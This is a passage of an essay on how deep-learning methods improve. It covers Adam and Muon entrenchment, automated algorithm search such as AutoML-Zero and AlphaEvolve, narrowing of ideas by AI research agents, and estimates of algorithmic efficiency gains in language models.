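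Kunstner lists more than 80 optimisers, including AdamP, AdaBelief, NosAdam and four different ones called SAdam, and remarks that researchers propose solutions faster than they can understand them. It has clearly become easy to invent an optimiser, but not to invent a better one. Schmidt (2025) reports in *Why does Adam work so well for LLMs?* that only one method, itself a variant of Adam, beat an Adam-type baseline in the self-tuning part of AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms. This is compatible with Kaznatcheev and Kording's mechanism, which makes failures rarer without making improvements common, but it means that the number of new methods is a bad measure of progress.

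### When everything else fits Adam

Parts that fit together can also slow a field down. If researchers choose many components because they work with Adam, replacing Adam may break all of them. This entrenchment works against deconstraints. In December 2020, Orabona suggested on his blog that Adam might be the best optimiser only because people keep the architectures it works on. Someone with a new architecture tries it with Adam and abandons it if training fails, even though it might have trained with another optimiser. This is like everyone in the two-settings example leaving the second setting at 4 and concluding that 4 was the only good value for the first.

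Schmidt objects that architectures for images have changed too, yet Adam does not usually beat stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on images. He attributes Adam's lead on language to rare words. A few words such as "the" appear constantly, but most are rare. SGD learns the rare ones slowly, while Adam makes similar progress on rare and common words. In work led by Kunstner, Schmidt's group made a version of a handwritten-digit dataset with many rare labels, and Adam beat SGD on it. Adam also beat SGD on a simple linear model, which has no layers that anyone could have adapted to Adam.

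Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested both ideas. They tuned the step size and the momentum (which averages recent gradients) for each optimiser separately. In one experiment, they took ResNet50, an image network from 2015, and added three features of the newer ConvNeXt one after another. Layer normalisation replaced batch normalisation, GELU replaced ReLU, and depthwise convolution, which filters each channel of an image separately, replaced the ordinary kind. These are the training errors after one pass through a large set of images:

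| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | −13.0% |
| + layer normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 | −7.3% |
| + GELU | 6.275 | 6.306 | +0.5% |
| + depthwise convolution | 6.071 | 6.791 | +11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | +15.5% |

A researcher would prefer ConvNeXt to ResNet50 after testing only with Adam, but ResNet50 after testing only with SGD. Orabona's argument depends on this kind of reversal. The older network with the older optimiser, ResNet50 with SGD, has the lowest error in the table, although training lasted only one pass over the data and the figures don't measure accuracy on new images.

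The experiment doesn't show why people adopted these features, and something else must explain Adam's lead on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite AlgoPerf results in which Adam did better than SGD at training LSTMs for speech recognition. LSTMs date from 1997 and Adam from 2014, so nobody chose the LSTM to suit Adam. Rare words don't fully explain Adam's lead either. When Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on human DNA, using only five symbols that were almost equally common, SGD still gave an error about 11 per cent higher than Adam did. But on images, a transformer did about 12 per cent better with SGD than with Adam.

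Larger batches also shifted the advantage towards Adam on text, images, DNA and molecules, though the crossover came at different batch sizes. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a model that compares simplified versions of the two optimisers. In the simplest case, a network with $d$ weights has a curvature for each weight, and $r$ is the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest. If $r$ is above roughly $d^{1/3}$, SGD does better in the model at every batch size. Below that, the simplified Adam either leads at every batch size or overtakes SGD once batches are large enough. For a million weights the threshold is roughly 100, so Adam does well when a few weights have much larger curvatures than the rest. That supports the idea that Adam helps by giving each weight its own step size. The effect of batch size also suggests another source of entrenchment, since modern hardware works best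 with large batches.

### What it takes to replace Adam

If entrenchment is strong, a new optimiser should need many other changes before it works. Muon is the best test because several developers of large models have adopted it, though they have not completely replaced Adam. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) looked at the 28 language models with the highest scores on a widely used index. Every optimiser their developers disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, and even the Muon runs used AdamW for the constants added inside each unit. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) notes that large-scale versions of Muon also use Adam for the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), the output layer and the normalisation layers.

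Muon's developers kept Adam for some layers because it seems to matter most there. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model with Adam in selected layers and SGD in the rest. Using Adam for the output layer alone removed 69 per cent of the gap between the two optimisers. Using it for the embeddings and normalisation layers as well brought the error to within 1 per cent of that with Adam in every layer.

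They also made Muon's steps resemble Adam's. *AdaMuon* (2025) multiplies each update $O$ by

$$\gamma = \frac{0.2}{\mathrm{RMS}(O)},$$

where RMS, the root mean square, measures the typical size of the numbers in the update. If that size is 0.05, the factor is 4. The result always has a typical size of 0.2, about the same as Adam's, so people can reuse step-size schedules that they tuned for Adam. This is a deconstraint, but one that preserves old settings which may not suit the new optimiser. *IMU-1* (2026) instead gave a Muon variant larger step sizes of its own. Changes to a small language model's architecture had lowered its error from 3.297 to 3.250 under AdamW. The new optimiser and a different kind of weight decay then lowered it to 3.125, so improvements made under AdamW were no obstacle to replacing it.

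Some components do work badly together. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) tested two substitutes for normalisation layers, Derf and DyT, in a billion-parameter model. At its published settings, Derf had an extra error of 0.66 when combined with Muon, but DyT did not. Weights grow about 2.2 times faster under Muon, which apparently pushes values into a range where Derf's output hardly changes. Lowering one of Derf's settings from 0.5 to 0.3 removed about 80 per cent of the extra error, though the test lasted only 1,000 steps and the lower setting may not be enough in a longer run. The result is close to a real case of the two-settings example, because a researcher who changed only the optimiser would have blamed Muon for a failure that a second small change could mostly fix.

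Muon can also make attention scores grow until training becomes unstable. These scores control how strongly each position in a text draws on the others, and a fix called QK-Clip limits them. But *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the scores did not grow during one kind of fine-tuning. Limiting them to 100 would have shrunk scores that were large by design in about 27 attention units, and QK-Clip did harm in some tests.

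*Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) puts the safeguard into the optimiser instead, so that it does not depend on the architecture. Where Muon evens out the strength of its update across directions, Musec only reduces the strengths that exceed a limit. It stayed stable at settings where other versions of Muon failed, and matched them when they were well tuned. A deconstraint should behave this way, reducing failures without improving the best result. *Distance-Aware Muon* (2026) does report a better result, from choosing the step size automatically. On a model of 124 million parameters, one version reached an error of 3.671, compared with 3.717 for the best fixed step size, and took about 5 per cent longer. Another version had a limit that needed tuning, and still did slightly worse than the fixed step size.

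Trained weights can also entrench an optimiser. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) points out that most open models were trained with Adam, and that simply switching to Muon for fine-tuning makes the results worse. The experiments suggest that Muon disrupts what the model has already learned, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. The gap between Muon and Adam narrowed with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Anyone who fine-tunes an Adam-trained model therefore has a reason to keep using Adam, even if Muon would have been better for training from scratch.

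## Can automated search find learning algorithms without human insight?

Researchers can use a search program that starts from nothing to test how far variation and selection get by themselves, because it has no old components to preserve and uses no theories about why they work. Such a search is also easier to study than the cultural evolution that Kaznatcheev and Kording describe, because researchers control the source of the variants and the criteria for copying them.

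### Starting from empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Earlier attempts to automate neural network design had mostly rearranged layers that experts had invented.

Each algorithm was a short program in three parts. Setup set the starting values in memory, Predict turned an example into a prediction, and Learn, which could also use the right answer, changed the values. The programs could use 65 operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The team picked operations that people typically learn by high school, and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. To score a program, the system ran Setup once, alternated Predict and Learn on the training examples, and then ran Predict alone on new examples.

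Each processor core had its own population of 100 to 1,000 programs, which all started empty. In every cycle, the system picked ten programs at random and copied the best one, a method called tournament selection. It usually mutated the copy. Then it deleted the oldest program. A mutation inserted or removed an instruction, replaced every instruction in one of the program's three parts, or changed a detail such as a constant.

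Nearly all programs of this kind are useless. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat the standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as often as random search did. Evolution's advantage grew on harder tasks, because a half-finished program could score slightly better than others and become the parent of a better one.

The team then tested whether evolution could rediscover neural networks. They generated data using small two-layer ReLU networks with random weights. When the search used data from only one such network, the winning program contained that network's weights. With data from many networks, memorising weights no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned them by backpropagation.

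In the main experiment, the programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs. The winner beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent in 13 of 20 runs. Real and colleagues then tested the best program on larger versions of the images and on three other datasets. These are its accuracies on two-class tasks:

| Dataset | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
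|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet (reduced) | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The comparison was fairer than many in the optimiser literature, because the team used as much computation to tune each of the two baselines as to find and tune the evolved program. That program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled every gradient to the same length, and combined the weights from all its training steps. Researchers already knew versions of these techniques.

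The search needed very roughly 9 to 43 trillion candidate programs in the main experiment. This estimate is based on 10,000 processes, runs that generally lasted five days, and a rate of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core. The system did not fully test every program, because it reused old scores for duplicates and stopped testing poor programs early.

Unlike historians of deep learning, Real and colleagues could also repeat the evolutionary process under different conditions. They started 30 populations from a working neural network and gave them only 80 training examples. In eight of them, evolution added noise to the ReLU, which helps to prevent memorising. This happened in none of 30 populations with 800 examples. When training had to be quick, all 30 populations evolved a step size that shrank over time, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time. Drift would not produce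 such differences. With ten kinds of object instead of two, 24 of 30 populations began to calculate the step size from the average weight. The team could not explain why, so selection seems to have favoured something that nobody understood, as with SwiGLU.

### What the researchers had already chosen

The rediscovery of backpropagation is the most striking result, but it also had the most help. For that experiment, the team allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each part to match the known solution. One of the operations was a step function, which gives 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. This is the slope of ReLU, so the search had to find where to use it but did not have to derive it.

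The main experiment is better evidence because it allowed up to 58 operations in each part and programs of varying length. But people had still decided what counted as a good score, and that an algorithm should take examples one at a time and have separate parts for predicting and learning. Some evolved programs also calculated a setting from numbers that happened to give a good value on the training tasks, so someone had to find the line responsible afterwards and replace it with a constant.

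The programs couldn't represent convolution or batch normalisation, so the experiment didn't test whether blind search could have found the designs that made deep learning successful. It does show that selection can assemble several useful techniques without any insight into how they work, if people have set up the problem well.

### Language models in place of random mutation

Most random edits make a program worse or stop it from running. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose edits that usually run and have some purpose. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes language models in this role as "mutation operators".

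The best-known system of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with other programs that may be useful as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores.
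3. A language model replies with edits to the parent.
4. The system runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not settle on one design too early. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. Each test can therefore use much more computing time, up to about 100 hours.

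AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers. The textbook method multiplies individual numbers 64 times. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve's needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Some other methods use fewer than 49, but they either cannot be applied repeatedly to larger tables or work only in a special kind of arithmetic.

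AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent. The program began as a standard one that used Adam, and over 15 mutations it acquired AdamW, smaller starting values, noise in the gradients, and a penalty that pushed numbers towards whole or half values. AlphaEvolve had in effect improved a training recipe, though for a very unusual task. People had helped here too, because the prompt asked for solutions close to whole or half numbers.

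The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent, a language model combined with a program that lets it use tools and edit files. According to The Decoder, the agent rewrites its own Python code to create versions with different tools, workflows or strategies, and the system tests them on programming benchmarks. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that new agents join a growing archive and that any agent in it can become a parent. A mediocre agent can therefore still have successful descendants.

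The agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds, according to a summary on the paper's Hugging Face page. An open-source agent designed by people scored 53 per cent. The search therefore came close to human design, but it found better ways to use a language model, not better ways to train one. Sakana AI also argues that getting better at coding makes an agent better at improving itself. That is plausible, although fixing a known bug and thinking of a better agent may require different skills.

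### Speeding up training code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported results from a test that the company runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

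These are Anthropic's figures for its own products. The company warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be read as a real-world gain in training speed. The human figure is hard to compare with the others because it gives the time to reach a fixed target, not the best a person could do. Since the code has to pass the same checks afterwards, much of the gain may come from running the same calculations more efficiently, which is useful but not a new way of learning.

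Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to automated discovery of a learning method. The task was to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would with correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which is also a common problem with methods that people select on small models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

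All these successes depended on a score that a computer could calculate fairly quickly. Given such a score, variation and selection can evidently be enough to find good solutions. Benchmarks have provided deep learning with such scores for much of its history, so these successes make Kaznatcheev and Kording's account more plausible. But they don't explain how people came to ask the right questions or build the right benchmarks.

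### Where the proposals come from

Language models bring to automated search a record of what worked before, which AutoML-Zero lacked. In an example that Novikov and colleagues use to illustrate AlphaEvolve, the language model replaces Adam with AdamW in an image classifier on the grounds that AdamW "is generally a better choice". This advice was already common among researchers, and the model repeated it without having tested the two optimizers.

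AlphaEvolve's success cannot show that search works without human insight, because decades of human insight went into the text that trained the language models behind its proposals. Those proposals are therefore a form of inherited culture. Some later systems add more human insight. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) argues that AlphaEvolve is limited when it must generate hypotheses without outside information, and adds a search of the scientific literature.

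Search systems that use a language model trained on the research literature are a poor test of blind variation but quite a good model of a research community, where people also start from what they have read. To separate the effect of the search from that of the literature, one could train a language model only on texts from before 2014 and see whether the search arrives at Adam. Success would show that the idea could be reached from the earlier literature, which we can't conclude when the training data already describes Adam.

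Inherited ideas may help less when they can't be quickly scored and corrected. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two attempts to have agents answer research questions from unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers were impressed by the literature review and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments. They also noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled the researchers' own first approaches. But the agents did not substantively answer either question, and they committed to unpromising ideas too soon, even though their instructions set a minimum time for exploring.

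### Do AI agents narrow the range of ideas?

Selection needs variety, and there may be less of it when thousands of researchers ask the same few language models for ideas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five agent designs and five language models. The agents received five related papers at a time, and all but the simplest design could search for more.

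Tang and Yang represented each idea as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They measured the breadth of an area as the average distance between pairs of ideas (one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists). The agents' ideas had a breadth of 0.554, which is 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 for human papers in the same areas. The agents' ideas were less broad in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics.

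Asking for originality did not solve the problem. One design told its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", and its ideas had the lowest breadth of the five designs. Combining different language models did not close the gap either, since the average distance between ideas from different models was still only 0.570. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap of the language models.

The agents' ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322 from their centre, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The agents' ideas covered 28.5 per cent of the following year's most common research keywords, while the human papers covered 36.5 per cent.

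These comparisons have weaknesses. Language models write in a more uniform style than people do, which could make their ideas look more alike than they are. A human paper may also cite one of the five starting papers for a minor reason and be about something else. The difference in breadth, 7.5 per cent, is also modest. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that even a much larger difference would be easy to miss, because people usually rate the novelty of one idea at a time. A thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow the same few templates.

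The difference could also grow if agents can see what other agents prefer. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had 1,000 agents, all using the same language model, choose what to read from the 114 regular research articles that a leading economics journal published in 2025. Half the agents could see how often earlier agents in their group had picked each paper. That half chose 73 different papers in total, while the half that chose independently chose 90.

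In a second experiment, Chupilkin credited randomly chosen papers with five selections they had not received. Later agents then picked them 60 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent when the same papers started from zero. The agents clearly conformed, but they were choosing economics papers to read, not algorithms to copy, so the size of the effect may not carry over to machine learning.

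According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), language models tend to produce ideas in narrow clusters, and adding more agents may not help. Some newer methods try to counteract this narrowing by searching with a population of hypotheses and explicitly rewarding diversity, much as AlphaEvolve's database does.

### Faster search and the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways a population can adjust to a new environment. In Darwinian adaptation, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, and the population changes only because better-adapted lineages grow faster. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals can also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed adaptation, individuals can also generate several variants of themselves, decide how many to try, and keep the best. Agent-directed adaptation resembles guided variation by a researcher who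 tests many versions in private before publishing one.

If $g_t$ is the gap between a lineage's behaviour and the best possible behaviour in generation $t$, the agent-directed model is

$$g_t = (1-\lambda)(1-\rho U_t)\,g_{t-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the gap that learning closes, $\rho$ is the largest share that a single variant can close, and $U_t$ is the highest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each variant. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.5, learning alone leaves 90 per cent of the gap after one generation. On average, adding one variant leaves 67.5 per cent, and adding nine leaves 49.5 per cent. Even an unlimited number would leave 45 per cent, so extra search soon brings little benefit on a hard problem.

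Lo and Zhao prove that, if learning is effective enough, agent-directed adaptation is the fastest of the three variants in their model and Darwinian adaptation is the slowest. This ranking depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Every variant moves in the right direction, and the Darwinian one has no mutation, so a population that starts without the right behaviour never acquires it. AutoML-Zero started with empty programs and succeeded because it had mutation. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are closer to the agent-directed variant, although people set their targets.

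In the model, if the target is wrong, generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, but it may take a long time.

This is a particular risk for systems that evolve research ideas without testing them. *EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) describes a system that recombines and varies clusters of scientific concepts, generates ideas from them, and keeps the clusters whose ideas a language model rates highly. The reviewers in the evaluation were also language models, and they gave the system's ideas an average score of 4.90 on an imitation of a major conference's review form, compared with 4.68 for the next best system. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an earlier study in which a language model's ideas received higher ratings for novelty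 than experts' ideas. When researchers carried out ideas from both sources in a follow-up, the ones that had looked highly novel as proposals turned out weaker than they had seemed.

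## How much of the efficiency gain came from a few large changes?

Researchers usually measure how much an idea improved deep learning by the computation it saves, since high ratings for the idea don't show this. Computation gives them a common unit for comparing different kinds of changes, such as a new architecture and a better schedule of step sizes. They count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. If a new algorithm needs 1 million FLOP to reach the error that the old one reached with 10 million, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

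### A gain that grows with the budget

Most earlier studies treated an invention's compute-equivalent gain as a fixed number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) lets it vary with the amount of computation. If the old algorithm needs computation $C$ to reach some level of performance and the new one needs $C/f(C)$, then the compute-equivalent gain at $C$ is $f(C)$.

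The gain might vary even if neither algorithm changes. Suppose two algorithms have the same error after one unit of computation, but each time they halve their error, the old one needs 1,000 times as much computation and the new one needs 100 times as much. The gain is 10 after the first halving. After the second, the old algorithm has needed a million units and the new one 10,000, so the gain is 100. After the third, it is 1,000.

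Real language models behave in a similar way. Their error $L$ usually follows a curve of the form

$$L = E + kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The scaling exponent, $\alpha$, sets how quickly the rest of the error falls. Setting the errors of the two algorithms equal gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_{\text{old}}}{k_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}.$$

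If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every budget. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows with the budget, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

### A trend in published results

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), gives the best-known estimate of the total gain. They collected results for over 400 language models on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. For 231 of these, published between 2012 and 2023, they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the error. They started with Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla curve, which predicts error from parameters and data, and assumed that each parameter and each token also became more useful at a constant yearly rate.

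On this model, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months in the conference version. Extending the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues called this figure a naive extrapolation and did not observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data, but other authors often quote it as a measurement for 2012 to 2023.

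They estimated that the computation used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period. Because gains multiply, their shares of the total are calculated using logarithms. For example, when a tenfold gain and a hundredfold gain combine to make a thousandfold gain, the first contributes one-third and the second two-thirds. By that method, computation accounts for nearly three-fifths of the combined growth and better algorithms for the rest.

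To isolate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term that lowers a transformer's error by a fixed percentage compared with other architectures. In the March 2024 version of their paper, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is 7.2, or about 20 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. In the conference version, the gain is 9.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 4.3 to 34.5, and the share is 23 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to Ho's paper, but the nearest figure there is 61, an earlier estimate by Hernandez and Brown for translation between English and French. The transformer was therefore a large step, but more than three-quarters of the progress on the logarithmic scale came from elsewhere, which would suit an account based on the accumulation of many changes.

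However, that method could hardly have produced a very different answer, because a fixed percentage reduction in error makes the transformer's gain almost the same at every compute budget. The gain rises only from 8.4 at $10^{22}$ FLOP to 9.6 at $10^{25}$. Ho and colleagues also tried models in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well, so we can't tell from the published results whether the gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress from a newer collection of results, but it has too few suitable models to test this.

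Ho estimates that progress was slightly faster after the start of 2018 than before. This is some evidence for a steady stream of inventions, because progress should have slowed after the transformer arrived if it had been pivotal and later changes minor. The evidence is limited, though. If the transformer's advantage grew with the training budget, that one invention could have kept the trend going for years as developers spent more.

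### Small changes, separately and together

Gundlach and colleagues approached the question by experiment. They trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters with modern components, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and compared the computation needed to reach the same error. These are the gains from the newer version of each component:

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
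|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GELU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Recent step-size schedules | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than twofold, and together they produce a smaller gain than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the original of 2017, by reverting the activation function, normalisation, position encoding (how the model represents word order) and schedule together. The product of the separate estimates implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Likewise, they predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but measured a gain of 7.9 times.

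Almost all of that second shortfall comes from the same four changes. Dividing out their contribution leaves a predicted gain of 6.1 (21.7 ÷ 3.55) for the step from LSTM to retro transformer, close to the measured gain of 5.9 (7.9 ÷ 1.33). The estimate was therefore about right for the change of architecture but too high for the later refinements.

Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because nothing else in it suits the engine. Suppose a network needs one unit of computation when two parts are both new, and two units when either or both are old. Each ablation then suggests a gain of 2, and multiplying them predicts a gain of 4, but upgrading both parts only halves the computation. Settings may also explain part of the mismatch. They retuned the step size after each ablation, but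 other settings presumably still favoured the modern design.

Researchers normally ablate a finished model, whose parts they chose to work together, so collections of ablations such as Spiro's will tend to exaggerate what each part contributed. This interaction between parts is also some evidence against the idea that deconstraints have freed each part of a network from the others.

The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55 but still below it.

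### From small models to the budgets of 2023

At this small scale, the gains fall far short of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the measured 7.9-fold gain by published estimates for three changes they had not tested: better datasets, better ways to split text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The result was about 76-fold. Either Ho's total was far too high, or some of the gains were larger in larger models.

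Researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on text from the web. They tuned the step size separately for each architecture and fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Within the range of the experiment, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target error fell from 5.3 to 4.4.

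Gundlach and colleagues treat the four later refinements as scale-independent because the two transformers have such similar exponents. Extrapolated from $10^{16}$ FLOP to the compute budgets of 2023, the difference of 0.004 would roughly double the modern transformer's advantage, but that advantage would still be tiny compared with the LSTM's disadvantage.

The second scale-dependent change is Hoffmann's correction to the 2020 OpenAI study, led by Jared Kaplan, on how to divide a budget between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues call it Chinchilla rebalancing. At a budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The curve fitted for Chinchilla gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, which is more data than the usual standard of 20 tokens per parameter. The second model has the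 lower error for the same computation. A still smaller model balanced by the Chinchilla curve would match the first model's error with 3.7 times less computation. The two rules differ more as budgets grow, so the gain rises from about 1.8 times at $10^{21}$ FLOP to about 7.3 times at $10^{23}$.

Gundlach and colleagues took $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023 and extended all their curves to that point:

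| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 8.13 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress. In the MATLAB contests, by contrast, tweaks contributed about three-fifths of the improvement. The transformer's share is also more than three times what Ho and colleagues estimated, mainly because the reconstruction allows its advantage to grow with the compute budget.

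The rebalancing is unusual as an invention because it partly undid a mistake, Kaplan's rule. Without that rule, the move from LSTMs to early transformers would have brought the whole, roughly 1,300-fold gain by itself. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, so the factor of 3.7 measures the difference between two recommendations more than a change that everyone made.

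They tested little of "everything else". Its factor of 2.6 is close to the product of 1.33 for the four refinements and the published estimate of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. If the refinements contributed a factor of 2.7, as the individual runs suggested, the share of the small changes would rise from 12 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

### How firm is the total?

The largest LSTM in the scaling runs used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the result depends on a straight-line extrapolation over five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope can change it greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two architectures' exponents by 25 per cent in each direction. When they kept the curves fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, inside the measured range, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponent, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two large changes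 accounted for most of the total in every case, so their rough share is much more reliable than the estimated total of 3,360.

The result is robust to errors in the slope, but not necessarily to poor training of the LSTM. The transformer's exponent matches other published work, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale that could support their LSTM exponent. They made a reasonable effort to train the LSTM well. A two-layer version did worse at every size, and removing dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered the error of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But they admit that a thorough search for better settings at every size could change the result. Developers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

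One training setting is especially questionable because the LSTM's error signal travelled back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use 128. This may have held back larger LSTMs more than smaller ones, if only the larger ones could have used distant words. But 128 tokens is still a short passage, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a greater advantage on long texts.

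The total also depends on which algorithm gets the 2023 budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Under the formal definition, the LSTM gets it, and $f(C)$ measures how much less computation the transformer needs to match the LSTM. The published curves then imply a gain of roughly 230 for the retro transformer with a well-balanced budget. The reported value of about 1,300 fits only if the transformer gets the 2023 budget and a hypothetical LSTM has to match it, which would take more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Both calculations are legitimate, but their results differ by a factor of more than five.

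The total has also changed between revisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues, in which the total gain was a factor of 6,930, including a factor of 2,700 from scale-dependent changes. The current total is about half the earlier one, but the factor for all other changes is still 2.6.

Ho's total of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the revised total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, errors in their exponents or a long tail of untested inventions could explain the difference. If small inventions explained all of it, small changes would account for 28 per cent of the logarithm of Ho's total, compared with 12 per cent of the logarithm of the revised total. The difference also depends on the dates. An eight-month halving time sustained from 2012 to 2023, the period that Gundlach and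 colleagues use, would give a total above 90,000, nearly 28 times the revised total.

There may be no gap to explain, though, because Ho's total could be much too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that Ho's method assumes all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some have better algorithms, which may affect the budgets they choose. Such a laboratory might use less data because it can already beat its competitors. Ho's method would then underestimate the benefit of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If laboratories with better algorithms tended to use more data, the error would be in the opposite direction.

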